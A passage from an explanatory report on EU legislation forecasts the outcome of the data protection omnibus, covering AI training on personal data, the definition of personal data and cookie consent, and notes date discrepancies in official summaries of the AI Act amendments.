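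The official summaries of the result were again unreliable on details. The Council's timeline gives 2 December 2027 as the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes, but the law, like the summary in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 2 August 2027. The timeline also says existing AI systems get three extra months to start marking AI-generated content, but the law gives them four, until 2 December 2026. Parliament had asked for 2 November, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and the Commission had asked for six months. A forecast using Parliament's date would therefore have been wrong by one month, and one using the Commission's by two. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the Council's timeline would have recorded Parliament's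 date as exactly right.

### The test still open: the data part

On the day it proposed the AI amendments, the Commission proposed a second omnibus on data protection, other data rules and cybersecurity. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament was expected to agree its position in February 2027, and trilogues can begin only after that. A forecaster in December 2026 therefore has the Commission's proposal and the Council's position, but not Parliament's.

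Three of the disputed points are specific enough to forecast.

- **AI training.** The Commission wants to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without people's consent. The Council would allow this where a company has a "legitimate interest", an existing legal ground in the GDPR, and would keep people's right to object.
- **The definition of personal data.** The Commission proposed changing it so that pseudonymised data could fall outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data have had names and other identifiers replaced, for example with codes, so that linking them to a person takes extra information. The Council left the definition alone but added rules on pseudonymisation that are also meant to help AI training.
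- **Cookie banners.** The Commission wanted websites to respect a choice that users make once, for example in their browser. The Council rejected this and instead lengthened the list of purposes for which websites need no consent.

The votes against the Council's position are a weaker signal than they look, because the three states have only about a fifth of the EU's population, too little for a blocking minority. The German objections that Rudl describes also concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training. Earlier reporting was more useful for forecasting. The data protection clauses matched a compromise that netzpolitik.org had described at the start of October, and the defeat of the Commission's cookie plan had been foreseeable since the summer, when Germany and France opposed it.

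Until Parliament adopts its mandate, a forecaster can combine a guess about its position with the success rates of its demands in older laws. Suppose there is an even chance that Parliament will oppose the permission for AI training. If it does, its demand has about a 25% chance of succeeding in full, so the permission has about a 75% chance of surviving. If it doesn't, all three institutions want some form of permission, and a 95% chance of survival is reasonable. The overall chance of survival is then about 85%.

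On the other two points, the Council has rejected the Commission's plan, so the forecast depends on Parliament. If Parliament also rejects the plan, it will almost certainly fail. If Parliament supports it, a reasonable starting estimate is the rate at which contested demands survive in some form, about 45%. If Parliament is equally likely to do either, the plan's overall chance of surviving in some form is about 23%.

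| Will the adopted law... | Forecast now | If Parliament says yes | If Parliament says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest? | 85% | 95% | 75% |
| narrow the definition of personal data? | 23% | 45% | close to 0% |
| make websites respect a choice set once, for example in the browser? | 23% | 45% | close to 0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the even chances stand in for knowledge of Parliament's groups. In this example, Parliament's vote can move the forecast on AI training by 20 points and the other two forecasts by about 45, because on those two the Commission would have an ally against the Council.

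The forecast on AI training covers only whether the permission exists. The conditions attached to it are much less certain, and they may matter more to the people whose data companies use. A large change to the Council's version is harder to predict because the GDPR's legitimate-interest ground would remain if the talks failed. Governments that mainly want to confirm that ground would lose little without a deal, so they have less reason to accept strict new limits from Parliament.

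This bill has no comparable deadline. The AI part had to become law before 2 August 2026, whereas the current data rules would stay in place if this bill failed. The forecasts in the table are therefore conditional on the bill passing.
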